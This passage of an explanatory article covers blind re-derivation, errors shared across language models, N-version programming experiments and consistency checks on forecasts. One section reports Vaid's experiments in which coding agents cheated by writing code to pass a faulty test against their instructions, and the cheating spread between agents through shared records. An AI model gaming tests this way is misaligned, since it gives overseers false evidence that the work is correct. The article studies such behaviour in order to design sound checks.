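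| Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges the answer it is shown | 84% | 73% | 1.15 |
| The model solves the problem again and compares | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| MirageCheck | 62% | 40% | 1.57 |

Solving again was slightly less informative than checking. It has the same weakness as repeating a question.

MirageCheck, the researchers' own method, instead turns a disagreement between the old and new answers into a neutral question. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other places it in the right, the model writes a question about which side the shadow is on. It answers that question from the image in a fresh conversation, without seeing either answer. It then compares its observation with the two answers, shown in random order, and decides which one the observation supports. This method accepted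 far fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones, and a ratio of 1.57 is still weak evidence.

These are small models reading difficult images, and they repeat the same misreading on each attempt. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly ran on one much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and worked from text that another agent had selected. The agents' success shows that re-derivation can find errors even when both attempts rely largely on the same model. How often it finds them depends on whether the errors are specific to one attempt or ones the model tends to repeat.

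### What two attempts can share

"Independent" can mean several things. Two attempts may be separate in one respect and share everything else, so it helps to list what they have in common:

| Shared | What separating it removes | An error that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The influence of earlier hints, drafts and partial results | The model subtracts 14 from 20 in every new conversation |
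| Answer | The temptation to justify a figure already in view | The re-deriver reaches "6% lower" without help |
| Method | A fault in one way of calculating | Both methods start from a wrong patient count |
| Model | Habits specific to one model | Both models confuse percent with percentage points |
| Training data | Misconceptions learned from the same texts | A spreadsheet correctly divides the wrong numbers |
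| Source material | Copying and labeling mistakes in one document | The trial's staff recorded some relapses wrongly |
| Problem statement | Ambiguous or leading wording | Everyone answers a clear question about the wrong outcome |

Starting a new conversation is easy, but it doesn't hide the answer if the tester pastes it in, as happened when the models in Jin and colleagues' main experiment judged their own errors. Even with the answer hidden, a second run of the same model has the same tendencies as the first. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, reports that two runs of Claude Opus 4.8 reached the same formula for a problem about grade inflation, using different approaches and without access to each other's output. Koren treats this agreement as a reason for more confidence in the formula, but describes the mathematics as unverified. The agreement does make a random slip less likely,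 but the runs could still share a mistake that comes from the model or from the published theory of grading they both started from.

Changing the method can help even when the model stays the same. For the relapse claim, one could ask how many of the 500 treated patients would have relapsed at the control group's rate. The answer is 100, and the 70 who did relapse are 30% fewer. This method avoids producing the two percentages that the model wrongly subtracts, and it also handles groups of unequal size correctly.

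Using a different model removes more of the shared sources of error, but models from different companies are trained on many of the same texts, and later measurements show that they make some of the same mistakes. A calculator or spreadsheet isn't trained on those texts, though the person who enters the formula has probably read some of them.

None of this helps if the source is wrong. Suppose someone copying the relapse table swaps the labels "Treated" and "Control". A second agent that receives the copy will calculate a risk of 20% for treated patients and 14% for controls, and conclude that treatment raised the risk by 43%. A different model, a statistician or a spreadsheet would produce the same figures. Their agreement shows that the result follows from the copy. To discover the swap, at least one re-derivation has to use counts from another source, such as the trial's original records.

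A source can also be accurate but incomplete. In one of Chen and colleagues' early tasks, about a bank's community program, the re-derivation agreed with the reference answer. But the scoring rejected an answer based on the program's California amount, even though an official source explicitly supported it. The re-deriver could not have caught this, because it had only the evidence another agent had chosen. Chen and colleagues therefore also use a reviewer who sees only the finished question, searches public sources and looks for other defensible answers.

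The problem statement is easy to overlook because every attempt needs one. Several careful people might answer 6 to "By how many percent did the risk fall?" if they take it to mean percentage points. One remedy is to have someone else write the question from its purpose, without seeing the original wording. Zhang and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a physics problem. The phrase "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N" could mean derivatives with respect to N or to its logarithm. They accepted either reading if the solver stated a convention and kept to it.

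If the re-derivation uses a different model, method and source, a match is strong evidence for the claim, but a mismatch could come from any of the three. Changing one at a time makes an error easier to locate.

### A blind protocol

The following procedure combines the practices of Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, with the relapse claim as an example.

1. State what the re-deriver has to find, including the population, unit, direction and precision, without giving away the result.
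2. Put the evidence and the task in a packet, and search it for traces of the earlier answer.
3. Write down what will count as a match.
4. Give the packet to a re-deriver in a new conversation with no access to the earlier work.
5. Save the answer and the working before anyone compares them with the original.
6. Have a third person or agent compare the results one by one.
7. Trace each important difference to its cause, and act on the cause.
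8. If the results match, go back to the source and examine what both attempts took for granted.

For the relapse claim, the packet might be divided like this:

| The re-deriver receives | The tester withholds |
|---|---|
| The table of patients and relapses | "30% lower" and any other earlier answer |
| "Find the relative difference in relapse risk between treated patients and controls" | The earlier calculation |
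| A request for a whole percentage and a direction | The rules for deciding what counts as a match |
| Permission to say that the table does not settle the question | Reviewers' comments and the results of other attempts |

Small details in the task can reveal the answer. "Find the reduction in relapse risk" reveals the direction of the effect, while "relative difference" does not. Chen and colleagues require labels to describe what an agent should measure, never what an earlier agent found, and they give the re-deriver neutral identifiers such as "output-001". In an earlier step of their system, a program removes the answer values from the task and confirms that none appears outside the quoted evidence. A tester could run a similar check by searching the packet for "30%", "0.7" and "lower".

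The re-deriver must also be able to answer that the evidence is insufficient. For example, if it is asked whether the treatment caused the lower risk, it should report that the table cannot settle this. In their instructions, Chen and colleagues warn against guessing in such cases. In their example, an agent reads a list of banks that do not belong to a category and wrongly concludes that a bank missing from the list must belong to the category.

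Saving the answer before revealing the original prevents anyone from adjusting it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues keep the solver's whole attempt, including unfinished parts, and store hashes of the problem statement and the full set of task files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does, so the researchers can confirm that a blind attempt was made on the final version of a problem. If someone edits the statement, the researchers ask for a new blind attempt.

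#### Deciding whether two answers match

For numbers, the tester should set a tolerance that covers rounding but excludes the likely mistakes. Half a percentage point is enough for the relapse claim, since 6% and 43% are far from 30%.

Calculations with rounded figures need a wider tolerance. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the profit margin of Public Storage, a storage rental company, fell by 1.2 percentage points in one quarter and by 0.5 points over the half-year, a difference of 0.7 points. Recalculating the difference from the dollar amounts gives 0.76, but both figures are right. Each published margin can be off by 0.05 points, and the comparison uses four of them, so rounding alone could shift the result by up to 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues never widen a tolerance during the comparison, because a tester who sees a near miss can always find a reason to call it a match.

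A re-derivation also needs a rule for signs and units. One answer in Zhang and colleagues' study had the opposite sign from the reference solution. The answer counted as an error because the solver had kept the problem's definitions, which ruled out a different convention as the explanation.

The tester can count two verbal answers as matching if each implies the other, which is the criterion used in semantic entropy. By that rule, "lower" alone does not match "30% lower". Listing acceptable alternatives in advance helps. Chen and colleagues, for example, ask how much of an insurer's improvement came from better underlying performance. Their scoring rules accept "limited", "minority" or "modest" in place of "small", as long as the answer also gives the calculated shares of 9.0% and 6.1%.

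#### What a disagreement triggers

A disagreement should start an investigation and not a vote. The cause determines the next step:

| Cause | Relapse example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The original answer is wrong | The model subtracted the risks | Correct it and redo whatever depended on it |
| The re-deriver is wrong | It read 70 as 10 | Start a new re-derivation |
| The question is ambiguous | "How much lower?" could mean 30% or 6 points | Rewrite the question and give it to a new re-deriver |
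| The evidence is incomplete | The table leaves out the group sizes | Find the missing figures or withdraw the claim |
| The cause is unclear | Neither attempt shows its working | Ask someone who took part in neither attempt |

In Chen and colleagues' system, the reference answer was repaired after comparison for 5.9% of the finance candidates and 16.2% of the law candidates. Sometimes the error was in the re-derivation instead. The first attempt to re-derive the answer to the Public Storage question left out one of nine required results, and a fresh attempt reproduced all nine.

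Repeating the re-derivation is reasonable when the tester can identify a mistake in it, but repeating it after every mismatch weakens the test. In the invented example from the first section, 90% of true claims and 9% of false ones passed a re-derivation, for a likelihood ratio of 10. If the tester allows up to three independent attempts and accepts the claim as soon as one matches, nearly all true claims will pass, but so will 25% of false ones (1 − 0.91³), and the ratio falls to about 4. The tester should record every attempt, including the discarded ones. Chen and colleagues allow at most two repairs for the same conflict and then drop the candidate.

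### Confirming that the attempts were separate

Agents told to work independently may still share a folder, a chat or a log of earlier results, and what they find there can change their behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured the size of this effect across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the record included a cheat that had passed, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbors, 44% of those with a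 cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In one experiment, marking bad work as rejected did not stop other agents from cheating after they saw it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating attempts, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. A refuted answer may therefore still influence the result if the re-deriver can read it.

Handing over to a new agent with only the previous agent's written notes removed most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat. When agents moved on to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. With a new agent, the figures were 39% and 32%.

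Agents can also behave alike without any contact. Vaid traced much of the cheating among agents with an empty record to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of the 68 agents working alone with that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence. Isolating the agents would not have removed this influence, because the sentence was part of the problem statement.

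The experiments concern rule-breaking in programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The percentages therefore do not measure how often a wrong figure would spread between agents working on something like the relapse table. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, if 20 agents had a common record, a tester who counts their matching answers as 20 re-derivations could be badly wrong.

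It is better to start each re-deriver in a new environment that contains only the packet, and to log every file it opens and every message it receives, than to rely on comparing the wording of the answers. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copied text would have found nothing. Messages from a coordinating agent deserve particular attention. In Chen and colleagues' system, the coordinator reads every result and also assigns the tasks, so it could pass on an answer by accident.

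A tester can also plant a false answer in the folder that should be out of reach, such as a note saying that relapse risk was "31.7% lower", a figure that no ordinary calculation from the table would produce. A re-deriver that reports 31.7% has almost certainly read the note. If it reports 30%, it may have worked alone, or it may have read the note and noticed that the figure was wrong. The tester can only tell which by checking the log.

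## Re-derivation by different models and the errors they share

If two different models both derive "30% lower" from the relapse table, the value of the match depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Software engineers have faced the same problem, and some of the clearest evidence comes from a 1986 experiment with student programmers, which researchers repeated with coding agents in 2026.

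### The chance that both sources are wrong

Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two sources. Let E₁ be 1 when the first source is wrong about a claim and 0 when it is right, and define E₂ in the same way for the other source. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the chance that both are wrong. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is this average minus the product of their separate averages:

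covariance = P(both wrong) − p₁p₂.

The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The term p₁p₂ is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the rest is the excess. The overlap can't exceed the smaller error rate, because a source can't share errors it doesn't make. It also can't fall below zero or p₁ + p₂ − 1, whichever is larger. Gorbett and colleagues illustrate the range with error rates of 10% and 5%. Independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of claims, but the overlap could be as high as 5%.

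Suppose the original model is wrong 10% of the time, the re-deriver is wrong 5% of the time, and each question has one right answer. The likelihood ratio of a match is then:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Ratio if shared errors always match | Ratio if half of them match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 19 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the re-deriver confirms 97% of the original model's right answers. It is also wrong on 25% of the claims that the original model gets wrong. If the two wrong answers always match, the ratio is 97 divided by 25, or about 4. A fairly modest correlation has removed most of the value of the match. (The correlation cannot reach 1 here because one source makes twice as many errors as the other.)

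Reducing the correlation does not help if accuracy falls too far. Suppose a tester replaces this re-deriver with a less similar model that is wrong 10% of the time, and the correlation falls to 0.2. Both models are then wrong on the same 2.8% of claims, slightly more than before.

Calculating these figures requires an answer key, although a later section describes a lower bound on shared error that does not.

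### Giving the same wrong answer

If two models are both wrong about a true-or-false claim, they must agree. On most other questions, they can be wrong in different ways. If one model answers "6% lower" and the other "43% lower", a tester who compares them will see that at least one answer is wrong.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) distinguishes joint failure from error agreement. *Joint failure* is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. *Error agreement* is the chance that they give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. The product of the two is the chance that the tester sees matching wrong answers, given that at least one model is wrong. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, at least one model is wrong on 12.5% of claims and both are wrong on 2.5%, so joint failure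 is about 20%. If error agreement is 50%, the product is about 10%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of error agreement. It used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on Helm. Choosing among the wrong options at random would have produced 13% and 33%.

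The researchers then used regression to estimate how error agreement varies with the characteristics of a pair. Adding up their coefficients gives these predictions:

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Different developers, average accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Same developer, average accuracy | 46% | 62% |
| Same developer and base architecture, average accuracy | 54% | Not available |
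| Different developers, both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 45% | 74% |

On both leaderboards, when two models got the same question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they shared a developer, but on Helm, the models' accuracy mattered much more. A tester who switches from one company's leading model to another's may therefore gain less independence than the different names suggest. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

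More accurate models may share more errors because they are becoming more alike, or because they no longer make the easy errors. Their remaining errors may come mostly from questions with one very tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer would count as sharing an error. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and some questions are harder.

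They also tried using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, since it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This effect was often largest for models from the grading model's own developer. The grading model understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when it had missed those questions itself.

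Those leaderboards are now old, but the pattern persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, though with 15 models and only a few options, some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

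Checking whether each model repeats its answer does not reliably filter out these shared errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, each had usually chosen it in a large majority of its repeated samples. The comparison is small and exploratory, but in those cases a tester who repeated the question and then asked another company's model would have got the wrong answer both times.

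### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. Some engineers also proposed testing programs by running two versions on many inputs and treating matching outputs as correct. Both ideas assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input.

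Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They chose a program for a hypothetical missile defense system. It reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 results, including intermediate ones, and they counted a program as failing on an input if any of these results was wrong.

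Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

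The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. A shared education at one university could not explain the overlap, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

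Roughly half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the limited precision the specification required. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a line, allowed for an angle of 180 degrees but forgot that the angle could also be zero. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37, all of them among the 231, because the rest of their code differed.

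### The experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The systems ran 23 models between them, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, giving 69 configurations. Twelve did not produce the required program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and four failed at least one of the 200 acceptance tests. The other 48 were then tested on the million inputs.

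| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, observed | 1,255 | 429 |

These figures do not establish that agents write more reliable programs than people do. Shape of Code points out that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one.

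The failures again coincided far more often than independence predicts, and using different agent systems helped only a little. When both programs in a pair had failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems. Programming language also made little difference, and the same fault appeared in all three languages.

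Most of the trouble came from two conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Both depend on whether three points "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. To check this, a program has to find the smallest circle that contains the points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all of them has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 6.

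Conditions 3 and 10 caused a different problem. They depend on whether the angle formed by three points differs from 180 degrees by more than a given amount. The specification's glossary allows programmers to measure the angle clockwise or counterclockwise because the result should be the same either way, and with exact numbers it is. But the required comparison function uses only six significant digits, so in a very close case the two measurements can fall on opposite sides of the limit. Some Gemini programs measured the angle in the opposite direction from the reference program and were counted as wrong, although the specification arguably allowed both answers.

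Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle errors much better than the circle errors. The circle conditions have only one reasonable reading, and the agents got the geometry wrong. Knight and Leveson likewise blamed none of the students' common faults on the specification.

### Why voting still helped

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and counted a group as failing on an input when at least two of its members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The share that never failed rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups (11,844).

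This is compatible with the coincident failures because voting can correct any fault that only a minority of the group has, even if the programs do not fail independently. The published totals fit exactly if 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others failed together on about 10 more. On that reconstruction, the 5,406 groups with at least two of the 18 fail on all 419 inputs, while a group with only one of them outvotes it. The two other programs cause another 46 groups to fail, which leaves 11,844 groups that do not fail.

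The same arithmetic shows that voting would backfire if more than half of the programs shared a fault. With 18 faulty programs out of 48, 38% of single programs have the fault and 31% of groups have a faulty majority. If 30 of the 48 had shared the fault, those figures would have been 63% and 69%.

Much of the drop in average failures also comes from one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. No other program shared most of those failures, so almost any two others could outvote it. Without that program, the drop in the reconstruction is smaller, from 173 failures to 123. Protection against an occasional very bad source is still valuable, and the worst group of three failed only 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

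Someone testing a claim needs to know whether a match can be trusted. If 18 programs share a fault, then in 153 of the 1,128 possible pairs both programs are wrong on the same 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues do not report how often the wrong outputs also matched, but a common fault in a yes-or-no condition would often produce the same wrong result. The acceptance tests would probably have missed the fault, because one that affects 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of getting through 200 random tests.

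### Failures across many programming problems

The missile program is a single task, and its results might depend on a few awkward conditions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt. The study left out problems too easy or too hard to reveal differences, then discarded programs that failed three basic tests.

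For each pair of programs, the study compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, they would share two failures on average by chance (4 × 5 / 10). On average across problems, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. For edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average was 72%.

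Voting again helped, but not by much. The average chance that a solution passed every test rose from 88% for one program to 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. The researchers also calculated what share of the possible gain under independence each kind of group achieved:

| What the three programs have in common | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
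| Kind of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model made the most difference, and asking for an unconventional solution made very little. Even so, no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time. The strongest combination of two models reached 97%. The study did not include the largest models, so current leading systems might do better.

The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. For one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, they examined 34 faulty programs that failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs shared the same underlying fault, relying on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignoring where the values were. Comparing which tests two programs fail can therefore underestimate how much their reasoning has in common, as it would have for the 1986 programs that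 failed 231 and 37 times.

### Similar models or difficult problems

Errors can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common. Suppose two models always get the easy half of the questions right, while on the hard half each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the other. Each model's overall error rate is 10%, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both will be wrong on 1% of questions. They are actually both wrong on 4% of the hard questions, which is 2% of the total. The error correlation is 0.11, and it comes entirely from some questions being harder than others. Nogueira and colleagues have this problem because their chance calculation treats all tests as equally hard. They analyzed edge cases separately to reduce it.

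Tieman and Markou separate the two causes by estimating, for each pair of models, how often two wrong answers to a given question would match anyway. They base this estimate on the other 36 models in their study and use it as a baseline. A question with one popular wrong option raises the baseline instead of making every pair look similar, so agreement above the baseline is better evidence that the two models are alike. The method still can't detect a misconception that nearly all the models learned from the same texts, because that would also raise the baseline.

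They then looked for a way to choose models that make different errors. They collected answers to 100 open-ended chat prompts and measured how well the answers from each pair of models compressed together, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Answers with a similar structure compress better. Models whose answers were less alike on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave the wrong majority answer on 11.4% of questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7% for equally capable groups.

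Simply choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, is less effective. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge fixed claims and read each model's verdict from its internal states. With one method of reading them, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the shared errors came from the models' error rates alone, which changing the family does not reduce. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular pair one intends to use is worth measuring.

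Some errors remain no matter how many models are consulted. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. The 5.2% estimate is uncertain because there were so few problems, and some of the 17 may have faulty answer keys. If the keys are right, no vote among these models could score above 94.8%.

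Pairwise correlations can miss this because they don't show whether different pairs of models share errors on the same claims. For example, three models might each be wrong on 10 of 100 claims, with every pair sharing two errors. If all three share the same two errors, they will all be wrong together on two claims. If each pair shares a different two, all three will never be wrong at once, but two of the three will be wrong on six claims. Requiring unanimous agreement is safer when the pairs share different errors, while taking a majority vote is safer when all three models share the same ones.

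Shared errors in forecasting also come partly from the problem itself. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. If two forecasters each give an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, both have a large error even if 80% was the best possible estimate. Human forecasters face the same uncertainty, but their errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from different research, but the gap suggests that similarity between the models accounts for much of the remaining correlation.

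Switching models is most likely to remove an error that only one or a few models make. In the programming study, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with a particular timeout fault, and the strongest models never made the mistake. The circle fault was more widespread, but none of the 11 admitted programs from Codex failed on any input, so switching to Codex would have exposed it. Someone who picked two of the other agent systems could easily have got the same fault from both. When a problem is simply hard, a stronger model may help where a different one of similar strength does not. A calculation by another method, or a person with relevant expertise, could also catch an error that the available models share.

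A second model may reveal an ambiguity, though no model can remove it. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, describes using AI to help build five versions of a drawing program from one specification. When a user reduced a color's saturation to zero and raised it again, two versions restored the original color and two turned it red. The specification didn't define the correct behavior, so Hickey rewrote it. Most such gaps became apparent as soon as there was a second version to compare. Comparison reveals a gap only if the versions implement the specification differently. If every model misreads "By how many percent did the risk fall?" in the same way, their answers won't show that the question needs rewriting.

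## Using contradictions to find errors without an answer key

Asking a model related questions can also expose the "6% lower" error. Suppose the model states that 14% of treated patients and 20% of controls relapsed, and that the treated patients' risk was 6% lower. It may repeat all three figures every time, but a risk 6% below 20% would be 18.8%, not 14%, so at least one figure is wrong. The tester can work this out without the patient counts, an answer key or a second model.

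The simplest case is a claim and its opposite. If a model accepts both "the treated patients' risk was lower" and "the treated patients' risk was not lower", it is wrong about one of them, because exactly one is true, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Consistent answers can also be wrong. If a model gave 18.8% as the treated patients' risk, its three figures would fit together even though two of them were wrong.

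The proof also depends on having the correct rule for how the claims relate. For example, "the risk was 30% lower" and "the risk was 6 percentage points lower" are both true of the relapse table. A tester who treated them as contradictory would wrongly fault a model for accepting both.

### Testing systems that outperform people

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. A tester finds a set of questions whose right answers must obey some rule, then looks for model answers that break it. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. A rewording test is the special case where the rule is that the answers must match.

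They wanted a way to find mistakes in systems that no human is good enough to judge, and the best available example was chess. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any person, so nobody can say whether its evaluation of a difficult position is right. But even a beginner knows that some positions are equivalent. If a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating it changes nothing. If a player has only one legal move, making that move cannot change who is winning. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and Fluri and colleagues counted how often they changed when they should not have:

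| What changed | Positions | Evaluation moved by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board without pawns rotated or mirrored | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Leela's recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| White and Black swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it put Black's chance at 0% because the move allowed checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 7. A program that searched for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random questions can be too reassuring.

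Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. These models were not superhuman forecasters, but nobody could yet know the right answers. The table shows how often an inconsistency exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 31% | 13% |
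| Some quantities only move one way, such as the 100-meter world record | 42% | 16% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

Random variation explained less than a fifth of the large inconsistencies under rewording. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the first three rules but not on the last, Bayes' rule, which links four forecasts. Telling GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together cut its failures on the first rule to 3%, but its results on rewording got slightly worse and those on Bayes' rule did not improve.

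In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it denied bail, but granted it when Fluri and colleagues made the suspect's criminal record worse. People who disagree about who deserves bail can still agree that these pairs of decisions make no sense.

### Measuring a contradiction between probabilities

A pair of probabilities can be slightly or badly inconsistent, and betting provides one way to measure by how much. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. Someone could sell the forecaster two tickets at 60 cents each, each paying $1 if its candidate wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities rules out every guaranteed profit of this kind if and only if it obeys the laws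 of probability.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate the largest profit someone could guarantee per dollar staked. This figure is also a lower bound on error, because at least one of the probabilities must differ from its true value by that much. In one of their examples, a model was forecasting a stock's return:

| Return, in standard deviations | Model's probability |
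|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 40.0% |
| From 0 to 1 | 38.3% |
| From −1 to 1 | 81.7% |

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they fall short by 3.3 percentage points. At least one of the three must therefore be off by at least 1.1 points, a third of the gap. Across 100 cases with 14 probabilities each, the average guaranteed error was 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

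A model's errors can be far larger than its contradictions indicate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

### Whether inconsistent forecasts are less accurate

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether inconsistency predicts inaccuracy. They wrote ten rules for linked probabilities and applied them to forecasts by eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, with and without written reasoning. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and all had known outcomes that occurred after the models' training data ended.

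The forecasts were often inconsistent. For o1-mini, 58% of the website questions and their opposites were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Paleka and colleagues then compared each forecaster's inconsistency, measured by guaranteed profit, with its Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A positive correlation means that more inconsistent forecasters were less accurate:

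| Measure of the forecaster | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite not adding up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Different forecasts for reworded questions | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

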